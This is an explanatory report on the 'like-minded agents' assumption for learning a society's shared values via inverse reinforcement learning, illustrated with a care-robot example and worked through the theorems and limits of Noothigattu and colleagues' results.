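# The like-minded-agents assumption: learning a society's shared values from individuals' noisy reward functions

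## From one person's values to a society's

The like-minded-agents assumption is a hypothesis in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It holds that people's values are all noisy versions of one underlying set of values, which a machine could in principle learn by observing many people. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia formalized the assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (2021). They wanted to extend inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people value from what they do, from a single person to a whole society. To defend the assumption, they borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar, whose rules competent speakers know but sometimes break by mistake.

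Most of the machinery is older than the assumption, and researchers built it with one person in view.

### Rewards, features and policies

A system that has to act needs some way to rank its possible actions. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function. The reward function gives each action in each state a number for how good it is by someone's values. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. It may involve chance, as when a robot tosses a coin to choose between two routes.

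Few people could write their own reward function down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps likes the middle lane a little and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, and they doubted that they could say exactly how they traded these things off. Listing the considerations is much easier than pricing them. The considerations are the features, and the weights are how much each one counts. With φ(s, a) for the feature scores of action a in state s, and w for the weights, the usual assumption is that reward is the weighted sum:

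r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

A weighted sum of features cannot express the view that safety matters only after a patient has said what she wants, unless someone adds a feature for that condition. Abbeel and Ng showed that their method performs only slightly worse when the true reward is close to, but not exactly, a weighted sum.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a care robot looks after an elderly woman who has fallen before and wants to walk in the garden by herself. The robot can go with her (the balanced plan), let her go alone (wishes-first) or keep her indoors (safety-first). Each plan has a score on two features, respect for the patient's wishes and protection from harm. The scores come from a three-option test case that Noothigattu and colleagues used in their experiments. Three people give these features different weights: a nurse (1,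 1), the patient (2, 1) and her daughter (1, 2).

| Plan | Respect for wishes | Protection from harm | Reward, nurse (1, 1) | Reward, patient (2, 1) | Reward, daughter (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wishes-first | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Safety-first | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

For the patient, wishes-first earns 2 × 2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 3.5, the highest score in her column. The balanced plan scores highest under the nurse's weights, and safety-first under the daughter's. In general, if both weights are positive, the balanced plan wins as long as neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other. Weights can therefore change a fair amount without changing the plan, until a small further change does. For example, someone with weights (1, 1.4) still wants the balanced plan, but someone with (1, 1.6) wants the patient kept indoors.

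The example has a single state, so a policy here is just a choice of plan. When decisions follow one another, the reward of a policy π is the sum of the rewards it can expect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Because each reward is a weighted sum, one can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

R(π) = w·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose the robot repeats the balanced plan every day and γ is 0.9. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sums to 10, the feature expectations are (10, 10), and the policy is worth 30 under the patient's weights. Repeating the wishes-first plan gives (20, −5), which is worth 35 to her. Two policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same to everyone, whatever their weights.

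### Learning from one person's behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, by their own values.

A system could also copy what the person does. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city. A system that copies the expert can only reproduce those routes. A reward function carries information about why the expert chose them, so a system can use it to plan a trip that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application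 of the idea. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the resulting reward function improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The method of Abbeel and Ng is the classic one, and later results about many teachers lean on it. It needs the expert's feature expectations, which one can estimate by averaging over demonstrations, and an arbitrary policy to begin with. The algorithm then finds the weights under which the expert outscores that policy by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and searches again for weights under which the expert beats everything collected so far. It stops when no weights leave the expert ahead by more than a small number ε. At that point some random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations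 within ε of the expert's, μ_E. If the length of the true weight vector is at most 1, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

and the mixture does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own values. The argument works for every possible w, which is why the algorithm never has to find the right one. Abbeel and Ng are explicit that it may not.

That hardly matters for copying a driver on familiar roads, but it matters a good deal for learning someone's values, because behaviour in one setting fits many reward functions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, in which a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. In a less trivial case, a patient who gives both features some weight and always picks wishes-first reveals only that her weight on wishes is more than one and a half times her weight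 on protection. Weights of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (10, 1) all fit. If the robot is then given a riskier fourth plan with scores (3, −3), wishes-first is still better under the weights (2, 1), by 3.5 to 3, but the risky plan wins under (10, 1), by 27 to 19.5. A robot that had settled on the wrong weights would have looked perfectly aligned until the fourth plan was added.

Rawat and Rust describe the general problem that, without prior restrictions on the reward function, many reward functions fit the same behaviour but predict different behaviour once the environment changes. They also report that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the person's rewards up to a constant.

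People also make mistakes, hesitate and act on things that the model's features don't capture. Later methods therefore replace the perfect expert with one who takes better actions more often than worse ones. One such model, which Rawat and Rust cite, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data not used to fit it.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly collect a different kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward function fitted to these judgements then steers the model's further training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula that usually connects judgements to rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula:

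P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and the larger the gap between their rewards, the more predictable the answer. The patient values wishes-first at 3.5 and the balanced plan at 3, so by the formula she prefers wishes-first about 62 percent of the time. She prefers it to safety-first, which she values at 1, about 92 percent of the time.

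Learning from such answers means finding the weights that make them most probable. When reward is a weighted sum, this becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. As Liu and colleagues point out, the probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to the value of every plan changes none of them. Still, comparisons can provide more information than a single repeated choice. A patient with weights (4, 2) would prefer wishes-first to the balanced plan 73 percent of the time, and that frequency distinguishes her from the patient with weights (2, 1), though both rank the plans identically. This extra information depends on the formula correctly describing how noisy people's answers are.

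The figure of 62 percent could describe one patient who wavers, or a hundred patients of whom 62 always want wishes-first and 38 never do. If each of the hundred answers once and the answers are pooled anonymously, the two cases look the same. Applying the formula to such pooled answers assumes, as Liu and colleagues state explicitly, that everyone who answered shares the same underlying preferences.

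### Whose values

The best-known formal definition of alignment involves only one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff for both, but only the human knows it at the start. The robot should satisfy the human's desires rather than copy them. For example, if it learns by watching her in the morning that she likes coffee, it should bring her coffee, not want coffee itself. The human also benefits from teaching the robot, since a robot that understands her serves her better. The paper mentions a group of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

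But the robot in the care home already serves such a group. The patient, the daughter and the nurse want three different plans, and even if the robot knew all three reward functions perfectly, it would not know which plan to carry out. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment does not specify whose values are the target. Developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects often want conflicting things, and a transparent, well-functioning system can still serve some of them at the expense of others. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) also lists the population at large, vulnerable groups and policymakers as groups whose values could be the target.

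Researchers handle the values of many people in broadly three ways. The first is to keep those values separate. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes a society as clusters of people with similar value preferences, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person its own weight vector. The care robot would then follow the patient's weights when it looks after her, and her daughter's if the daughter needs care. This works less well when one decision applies to several people, as when mother and daughter disagree about this afternoon's walk.

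One can instead combine the different functions by some rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for taking such rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The choice of rule can change which plan wins. If the robot adds up the patient's and daughter's rewards, the balanced plan wins with 6 against 4.5 for each of the others, but if the two vote for their favourites, the balanced plan gets no votes.

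Alternatively, one can assume that there is a single underlying function, and that the patient's and the daughter's weights are each the underlying weights plus a random deviation. If the underlying weights are (1, 1), the balanced plan is the right one, although neither of them would choose it. Adding up their rewards led to the same plan, but only as a compromise between two people, which would not become more correct if the robot watched a thousand families. Under the new assumption, the plan is an estimate of what the underlying values recommend, so it could be mistaken, and more data might correct it.

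This assumption is common in practice, and usually made without argument. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most methods that learn from human feedback assume the data come from one reward function and treat disagreement as noise. This amounts to pooled learning, which fits one reward function to many people's data as if it all came from one source. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and colleagues grant that pooled learning has worked well on tasks where the judges largely agree. They argue that where the judges really disagree, it is no longer just estimation and becomes a way of combining preferences, using a rule hidden inside the fitting procedure.

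Noothigattu and colleagues at least made the assumption openly and gave two reasons for it. If people's reward functions differ greatly, a policy learned from all of them may not produce coherent behaviour. Judging a learned policy also requires a standard, which the underlying function provides. These are good reasons for a theorist to want the assumption, but not evidence that people satisfy it.

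## What it means for people to be like-minded

Noothigattu and colleagues state the assumption in one line. Write w* for the underlying weights and w_i for the weights of person i. Then

w_i = w* + η_i

and the deviations η_i are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that everyone's deviation comes from the same lottery, so nobody is more likely than anyone else to deviate far, or in a particular direction. "Independent" means that one person's deviation gives no clue to another's. If the underlying weights in the care home are (1, 1), the nurse deviates by (0, 0), the patient by (1, 0) and her daughter by (0, 1).

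The equation sets no limit on the size of the deviations. In one simulation, an agent crosses a room to fetch milk and passes babies on the way. The underlying weight is 0.5 for soothing a crying baby and −0.5 for disturbing a quiet one. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these as weights on ethical factors. They give each member of society a noisy version of the weights and let the standard deviation of the noise range up to 10. At a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 percent of this society would count soothing a crying baby as bad. At 10, 48 percent would, and they would still be like-minded by the definition.

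This matters for the first of Noothigattu and colleagues' two reasons for the assumption, the worry about incoherent behaviour. Suppose the robot imitates the patient half the time and her daughter the other half, so on some days it lets the patient walk alone and on others it keeps her indoors. Its average score is 0.75 on each feature, which is worth 2.25 to each of them. Both would prefer the balanced plan, which is worth 3 to each. The patient's and the daughter's weights still fit the equation, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee coherence, which depends on deviations being small enough that most people want much the same thing.

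Their other reason was that they needed a standard for judging policies. Given w*, the shortfall of a policy π is w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(π), where π* is the best policy for the underlying weights. Procaccia later worked without this standard. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats each reward function as somebody's own values and borrows its standards from social choice theory. One is that x percent of the people should be able to veto x percent of the possible policies. A theorist can therefore judge a collective policy without assuming like-mindedness, but can't then call the policy mistaken.

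### What else the model assumes

Comparing people's weights makes sense only if the weights attach to the same features. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the example of people who rate a model's answers for helpfulness. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may apply her own reading consistently for years, so asking her the same question again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

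The same thing could happen in the care home. Suppose the daughter gives both features a weight of 1, exactly as the nurse does, but believes her mother's real wish is never to see a hospital again. She then scores safety-first at 1 on respect for wishes, while the robot's table has −0.5. With her scores, safety-first is worth 3 and the balanced plan 2. The robot, using its own scores, would infer that she weighs protection more than 1.5 times as heavily as wishes, and would record a deviation that doesn't exist.

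Researchers can collect data that separate what people take a value to mean from how much they prioritize it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* makes this distinction and measures how well one agreed meaning represents the individual ones. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses comparisons in which each person judges two courses of action by her values overall and by each value separately. Answers of that kind would show that the daughter has an unusual reading of "wishes".

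People can share features and still be far from like-minded. Noothigattu and colleagues allow features as rich as those computed by all but the last layer of a neural network, so that people differ only in that layer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (2026)* describes a method with a similar structure but no common centre. It learns a handful of basic reward functions on top of one shared network and uses them to build a compact reward model for each person.

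The model also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, so a policy's average scores are enough to evaluate it. But a son might judge each day by whichever of the two considerations scores lower. To him, the balanced plan is worth 1 and the other plans are worth −0.5 each. A robot that alternates between wishes-first and safety-first averages 0.75 on each consideration, close to the balanced plan's 1 on each, yet every day is worth −0.5 to him. No pair of weights reproduces his values, so he has no w_i to compare with w*.

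Everyone must also face the same environment, with the same available actions and the same consequences. If the daughter keeps her mother indoors because she believes the garden path is icy, she and the nurse may share the same values and differ only in what they expect to happen. A system that treats their expectations as identical will wrongly attribute their disagreement to different values. Alamdari and colleagues keep the assumption of a shared environment, although they let a person's reward function include subjective beliefs.

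Finally, each person acts optimally according to their own weights. Otherwise, their mistakes would be taken for their values. For example, a nurse who wants the balanced plan but is too busy to accompany the patient looks like someone who favours wishes-first. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, observe that standard algorithms treat demonstrators of mixed quality alike and so pick up the flaws of the worse ones. Their method estimates each demonstrator's expertise while it learns.

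Most work on learning from comparisons handles mistakes more simply, by adding a rationality parameter β that multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 0, people choose at random. The patient's 62 percent preference for wishes-first over the balanced plan corresponds to β = 1, and would exceed 99 percent at β = 10. The people in Noothigattu and colleagues' model correspond to infinite β.

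### Three kinds of difference

With perfect choosers, the model can describe only one of the ways in which human judgements vary. It helps to name them.

Momentary inconsistency is one person answering the same question differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A lasting personal deviation is one person's stable difference from the centre, unrelated to any group pattern. For example, a patient may always have cared more about her independence than most people do. A group-linked difference is also stable, but the members of a culture, class, party or other group share it.

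Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a way to measure the stable part of disagreement. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as −1, and m is the average answer a person would give if asked the same question repeatedly. They define persistent disagreement as the variance of m across people. In the earlier case of 62 percent support for wishes-first, persistent disagreement is about 0.94 if nobody wavers and zero if everyone wavers alike, because m is then 0.24 for everybody. They also allow for people who have no preference and answer only because the form has no "neither" option.

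Their measure combines personal and group-linked differences, since both persist. Separating the two requires knowing who belongs to which group. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making (2018)* separates them using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model draws each respondent's weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the mean of their group, which may be a country, culture or region.

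One can put everything into a single equation for the weights that person i acts on at time t:

w_it = w* + g_i + η_i + ε_it

Here g_i is the shift the person shares with their group, η_i is the personal deviation, and ε_it is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The like-minded model is the special case in which g_i and ε_it are both zero. Each person has one fixed w_i and follows the best policy for it, so a patient who chooses wishes-first today will choose it again tomorrow unless another plan ties with it. Because g_i is zero, knowing a person's country or party would not help an observer predict that person's deviation.

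That makes "noise" a slightly misleading word for η_i. When the patient gives her wishes double weight, she makes no mistake by her own values, and her weights are noisy only relative to w*. The lapses of memory and attention behind the comparison with grammar would belong in ε_it, which the model leaves out.

### Unanimity, common interests and averages

People can be like-minded without all agreeing about anything. Halpern and colleagues define unanimity as a condition on the learning procedure, which must learn a reward that ranks one answer above another whenever every person prefers it. In a large like-minded society this condition may never apply. Suppose the underlying weights are (1, 1) and people's deviations from them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. The underlying values favour the balanced plan, but about 39 percent of people would prefer wishes-first.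 About 8 percent would even prefer a plan that scores zero on both features to the balanced plan, because their own weights are low or negative.

People with different values can also make the same choice. If the robot could only carry out the balanced plan or do nothing, the nurse, the patient and the daughter would all choose the balanced plan. So would people with far more extreme values, as long as their weights are positive. Their agreement would be due more to the limited options than to their values.

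People can also share values without having interests in common. Two patients who both care twice as much about their wishes as about their safety have identical weights, but they still compete if each wants to go out at three o'clock and only one robot is free. The model can't represent this conflict because an action has the same feature scores for everyone, so no single feature can stand for "my walk" for both patients. The model fits people who judge the same action from the same standpoint, as a panel of advisers might, better than people who each want something for themselves.

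Laypeople seem to separate what is shared from what is personal in yet another way. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior (2019)* reports experiments on how they infer norms from what others do. The results support the view that people understand norms as constraints shared across individuals, and preferences as particular to each person. The patients might all accept a rule about taking turns, for example, while each wants to go first. In the like-minded model, however, every weight is the sum of a shared part and a personal part.

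People aren't like-minded just because their weights have an average. Any collection of weights has one, including the weights of a saint and a torturer. The equation alone adds worryingly little to this. Suppose researchers draw people at random from any large population, choose any vector as w*, and call the remainder of each person's weights the deviation. The deviations will be independent and identically distributed simply because the draws were random, so the equation alone can't be false for a random sample.

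The assumption therefore restricts people's weights only through further conditions on the deviations. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that without some such conditions, no algorithm could find a policy that performs well under w*. For their guarantee about average performance, they assume that deviations on different features are independent and that extreme ones are rare. They assume that the deviations follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and the same spread on every feature, only when they turn to recovering the best option. The zero mean makes w* the average of people's weights.

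### Hard cases

Suppose the robot can report the patient's walks to her family. Half the town thinks this is kind and gives it a weight of 2, and the other half thinks it is a betrayal and gives it a weight of −2. The two halves agree on everything else. Everyone in town cares whether the robot reports the walks, but the average weight is zero, so a robot that acts on the average would be indifferent and might decide based on a minor factor such as battery life.

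This case meets the conditions for the guarantee about average performance. Deviations of 2 and −2 on one feature are not extreme in the relevant sense, and the other features have no deviations that these could depend on. But the guarantee weakens as deviations grow, so it would ensure little here. Noothigattu and colleagues mention that some people may consider a feature positive and others negative, which they describe as an obstacle to using an earlier algorithm that needs to know the sign of every weight.

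In another divided town, where half the people have the patient's weights and half have her daughter's, the balanced plan scores highest at the centre of their weights, just as it did when their rewards were added up. When rewards are weighted sums, the best plan at the average weights always has the highest average reward, so it can never be everyone's last choice. But that is no reason to think both groups were aiming for the balanced plan and missed.

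One could describe such a town with two centres instead of one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* looks for a set of clusters that fits the individuals well without using more clusters than necessary. Noothigattu and colleagues remark that clustering is a nonissue in their framework, which is true only because they assume a single centre from the start.

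A bias that everyone shares is harder to deal with, because it doesn't show up as differences between people. Suppose the underlying weights are (1, 1), but everybody, the old included, has learned to discount old people's wishes by 0.6. People's weights now scatter around (0.4, 1). Under those weights safety-first is worth 1.8 and the balanced plan 1.4, so the robot keeps its patients indoors. More data won't help, even if the robot can read each person's weights directly. If the personal scatter has a standard deviation of 1, a thousand people would give the average to within about 0.03 and a million to within about 0.001, but that average would still be near (0.4, 1) instead of (1, 1).

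The algebra is short. For any vector b,

w* + η_i = (w* + b) + (η_i − b)

The left side describes a society with underlying weights w*, and the right side describes one with weights w* + b and correspondingly shifted deviations. Every person has the same weights in both societies and so behaves the same way. With b = (−0.6, 0), the society that undervalues old people's wishes is indistinguishable from one in which those wishes really do matter less. Only someone who independently knew the mean of the deviations could tell the two apart. Assuming a mean of zero removes the ambiguity by stipulating that w* is whatever the society values on average.

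There is some evidence that the noise in human judgements is biased in one direction. In a dataset where people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on a scale of 100, than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. They conclude that inconsistency here is "not symmetric noise around a common mean". Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The finding also concerns momentary inconsistency, which the like-minded model leaves out. Still, it counts against the idea that errors cancel out if enough people are asked.

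In their ethics statement, Noothigattu and colleagues raise the related worry that learning from people whose values are not centred around a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour. They advise care in selecting the teachers. But selecting teachers with reasonable values already requires a standard of what is reasonable, which w* was supposed to provide.

The difficulty is that w* can be read in two ways. If w* is the truth about what matters, a whole society can be wrong about it, and the average of people's weights may miss it. If w* is the centre of what people value, the average matches it by definition, but that doesn't show those values are good. The theorems hold on either reading, though the choice between them matters most for someone who disagrees with everyone else and is right.

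Suppose 99 people have weights of exactly (0.4, 1) and one nurse has weights of (1, 1). She moves the average weight on wishes from 0.4 to 0.406, and the robot still keeps its patients indoors. If w* is the centre of people's weights, she is an outlier. If w* is the truth and happens to be (1, 1), she alone is right, but under the model she is right only by luck, because her personal deviation happened to cancel the common bias. Her behaviour does not distinguish her from someone whose weights are equally unusual but wrong.

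Her reasons might distinguish her, but the model contains no reasons. Suppose she persuades most of her colleagues by the end of the year. Their deviations are no longer independent, because the same person influenced them. If we read w* as the centre, the underlying values have changed, and the robot was right to keep the patients indoors in January but would be wrong to do so in December. If we read w* as the truth, the robot was wrong all along, though no amount of data from January could have shown it.

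## What can be learned if the assumption holds

Noothigattu and colleagues ask how well a system can act according to the underlying weights w* if people are like-minded and it has a record of one stretch of behaviour from each of them. The system has a full model of the environment but is not given anyone's weights.

The benchmark is the uniform mixture, the policy that picks one observed person at random and acts as that person would throughout. In the care-home society described earlier, with underlying weights (1, 1) and bell-curve deviations with a standard deviation of 1, about 22 percent of people would choose the balanced plan, about 39 percent wishes-first, and about 39 percent safety-first. The balanced plan is worth 2 by the underlying weights, and each of the others is worth 1.5. The uniform mixture therefore has an expected value of 0.22 × 2 + 0.78 × 1.5, or about 1.61.

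### Matching the average person

Standard algorithms can do about as well as the mixture without working out anybody's weights. They only need a policy whose feature totals are close to the average of the totals in people's behaviour. Write φ(τᵢ) for the discounted feature totals in person i's record. A policy π matches the average to within ε if

‖μ(π) − (1/n) Σ φ(τᵢ)‖ ≤ ε

Theorem 3.2 in the full version of the paper applies when every feature score lies between −1 and 1 and the vector w* has a length of at most 1. It states that a policy that matches the average to within ε/3 earns within ε of what the mixture earns by w*, with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough people n and enough steps L from each:

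n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

L ≥ ln(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ)

Here d is the number of features. The proof allows an error of ε/3 from each of three sources. First, the policy may not match the records exactly, but because reward is a weighted sum of features, a small gap in features can only produce a small gap in reward. Second, the records stop after L steps, but discounting makes the missing reward small. Third, each record is a single draw from what that person might have done, so the average over records varies by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of people needed to make this error likely to stay within ε/3.

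With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 and 95 percent confidence, the formulas require about 266,000 people and 44 steps from each. Total reward can't exceed about 32 under these conditions, so an error of 1 is around 3 percent of the maximum. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of people needed. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this number may be large, but point out that an earlier project of theirs had data from 1.3 million people.

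The theorem doesn't use the like-minded assumption. It holds for any collection of weights. Even in a village of saints and torturers, it would guarantee a policy about as good as following a randomly chosen villager. The assumption matters only for whether the mixture is worth imitating.

Noothigattu and colleagues name two algorithms that achieve the matching. One is Abbeel and Ng's method, with a single expert's feature expectations replaced by the average over many people. It has to output a random mixture of policies, because usually no deterministic policy matches an average over people who behave differently. With a single expert, the expert's own policy would match.

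In the care home, the average is about 0.81 on each feature. With only three plans, the robot can match it only by using the balanced plan 22 percent of the time and each of the others 39 percent, which would copy the society's disagreements exactly. If it had a fourth plan that scored 0.8 on both features, it could match the average almost as well by using that plan every day. Nobody would put this plan first, but the patients would know what to expect. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point in general terms. They believe a matching algorithm is the better way to combine people's behaviour because it pools everyone's, whereas the mixture follows just one person's policy on any given occasion.

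The other algorithm, Max Entropy, chooses among the many random policies that can match the same average. It picks the most spread-out distribution over courses of action that still gives that average. In this distribution, the probability of a course of action τ is proportional to e^(w·φ(τ)), adjusted for chance events in the environment. With two options and no chance events, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit w, the algorithm raises the weight on a feature if people's records score higher on it than the model's predictions, and lowers it if they score lower, until the features match.

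### How far the mixture falls short

The mixture's shortfall depends on the size of the deviations. Person i follows the policy πᵢ because it is at least as good by their own weights as the policy π* that is best for w*. Whatever πᵢ loses by the underlying weights, the person's deviation must therefore make up:

w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(πᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ·(μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*))

For example, the patient's choice of wishes-first loses 0.5 points by the underlying weights, but her deviation of (1, 0) adds 1 point in its favour.

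The right-hand side is at most the length of the deviation times the greatest possible distance between two policies' feature expectations, which is 2√d/(1 − γ). If deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ on each feature, their average length is at most σ√d. The mixture's expected shortfall is then at most 2dσ/(1 − γ), which is the gap of order dσ in Theorem 4.1.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a more complicated version of this bound, assuming that deviations on different features are independent and that extreme ones are rare. Both assumptions can be dropped if the deviations have finite variance, because the average length of a random vector never exceeds the square root of its average squared length. The deviations don't need a mean of zero either, because a bias that everyone shares counts towards their size.

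The guarantee is weak unless the deviations are small. With 10 features and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 200σ, while the worst possible shortfall is about 63. The bound is therefore uninformative once σ exceeds 0.32. At σ = 0.32, a typical deviation is as long as the maximum length allowed for w*.

The growth with d does occur in the worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem in which only one feature has any weight in w*, and one option has a modest score on that feature. The other options offer every possible bundle of the remaining features. With 10 features there are 512 such bundles, so almost everybody can find one that suits their own quirks. Each quirk is small, but several together can outweigh the first option's modest score, and a substantial share of people end up choosing a bundle that is worth nothing under w*.

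Their simulations suggest that matching works with far fewer people than the theorem requires. With only 50 people and 30 steps each, the matching algorithm and the mixture earned almost the same reward in both the milk-fetching task and a task where a boat sails around a grid with 10 features. Both did worse as deviations grew. When σ went from 0.5 to 1, the mixture's reward fell from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk task. At σ = 10, the mixture did about as well in the sailing task as sailing at random.

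More people wouldn't have helped. In the care home, the mixture is worth 1.61 whether there are a hundred people or a hundred million, because the share who choose badly, judged by the underlying weights, stays the same.

### Can any algorithm beat the mixture?

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, no algorithm can notice the pattern in people's deviations and correct for it, even with unlimited data. They report that the result surprised them and that they had spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

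Their construction starts from a problem like the care robot's, with scores adjusted so that exactly a third of people choose each plan. It then adds two more features, which one might call privacy and company, with the same scores dealt out in a different order. Here δ is a positive number, 0.5 in the care-robot example:

| Plan | Wishes | Protection | Privacy | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | −δ | 2 |
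| Wishes-first | 2 | −δ | 1 | 1 |
| Safety-first | −δ | 2 | 2 | −δ |

The balanced plan is best if the underlying weights are (v, v, 0, 0) for some positive v, and wishes-first is best if they are (0, 0, v, v). According to Lemma 4.2, people's choices split into equal thirds in both cases, so no amount of data could distinguish the two societies.

Theorem 4.3 adds a third pair of features, so that any of the three plans could be the best. An algorithm whose only information is that the choices split into thirds must give at least one plan a probability of a third or less. If that plan is the best, the algorithm earns no more than the mixture.

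The proof has a gap, though. In the first society, the underlying weights on privacy and company are zero, but by assumption each person deviates from them on every feature. Members of this society would therefore care somewhat about privacy and company, in one direction or the other, and this changes what they choose. With v = 1, δ = 0.5 and bell-curve deviations with a standard deviation of 1, about 37 percent of the first society choose the balanced plan, 26 percent wishes-first and 37 percent safety-first. In the second society, about 26 percent choose the balanced plan, 37 percent wishes-first and 37 percent safety-first. Given the choices of enough people, an observer could tell which society they came from.

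A general argument shows that adjusting the scores can't repair the lemma for bell-curve deviations. Suppose two societies have underlying weights w_a and w_b, the same distribution of deviations, and equal average feature expectations. We can pair each person in the first society with someone in the second who has the same deviation. The first person's policy must score at least as high on the weights w_a − w_b as the second person's, since otherwise one of them would do better by adopting the other's policy. Because the two societies have the same averages, the scores within pairs must be equal, with at most negligible exceptions.

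But under a bell curve, some pairs have deviations very close to −(w_a + w_b)/2. The first person in such a pair has weights of about (w_a − w_b)/2, and the second has the opposite weights. One picks the policy with the highest score on w_a − w_b, and the other picks the policy with the lowest. These scores can be equal only if every policy scores the same on w_a − w_b, in which case the same policy is best under both w_a and w_b.

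So if the distribution of deviations is known and allows every deviation, unlimited data identify a best policy. The argument holds for problems with one state or many, and it uses only the average features that the matching algorithms already use. Computing a best policy from those averages may still be hard.

The pessimistic conclusion still holds if nobody knows how the deviations are distributed. Multiplying the weights of everyone who chooses wishes-first by a thousand would change nobody's choice, but the average weights would then favour wishes-first. This new average could be called w*, and the deviations from it would still be independent and identically distributed with a mean of zero. The same rescaling works for the other plans. If people's choices split into thirds, an algorithm that uses only those choices can't guarantee picking the best plan more than one time in three, and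 the mixture already achieves that.

### Reading the whole pattern of choices

Noothigattu and colleagues do better than the mixture in problems with a single state, like the care robot's. They call this the inverse multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, the standard example of repeated choice among fixed options. They assume the deviations follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same spread on every feature.

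Under this assumption, any candidate for the underlying weights predicts what share of people will choose each plan. The algorithm looks for weights whose predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones. For the care robot, some candidates and their predictions are:

| Underlying weights | Balanced | Wishes-first | Safety-first | Best plan by these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 22% | 39% | 39% | Balanced |
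| (2, 1) | 26% | 61% | 13% | Wishes-first |
| (0, 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% | All equal |
| (−1, −1) | 1% | 50% | 50% | Wishes-first and safety-first |

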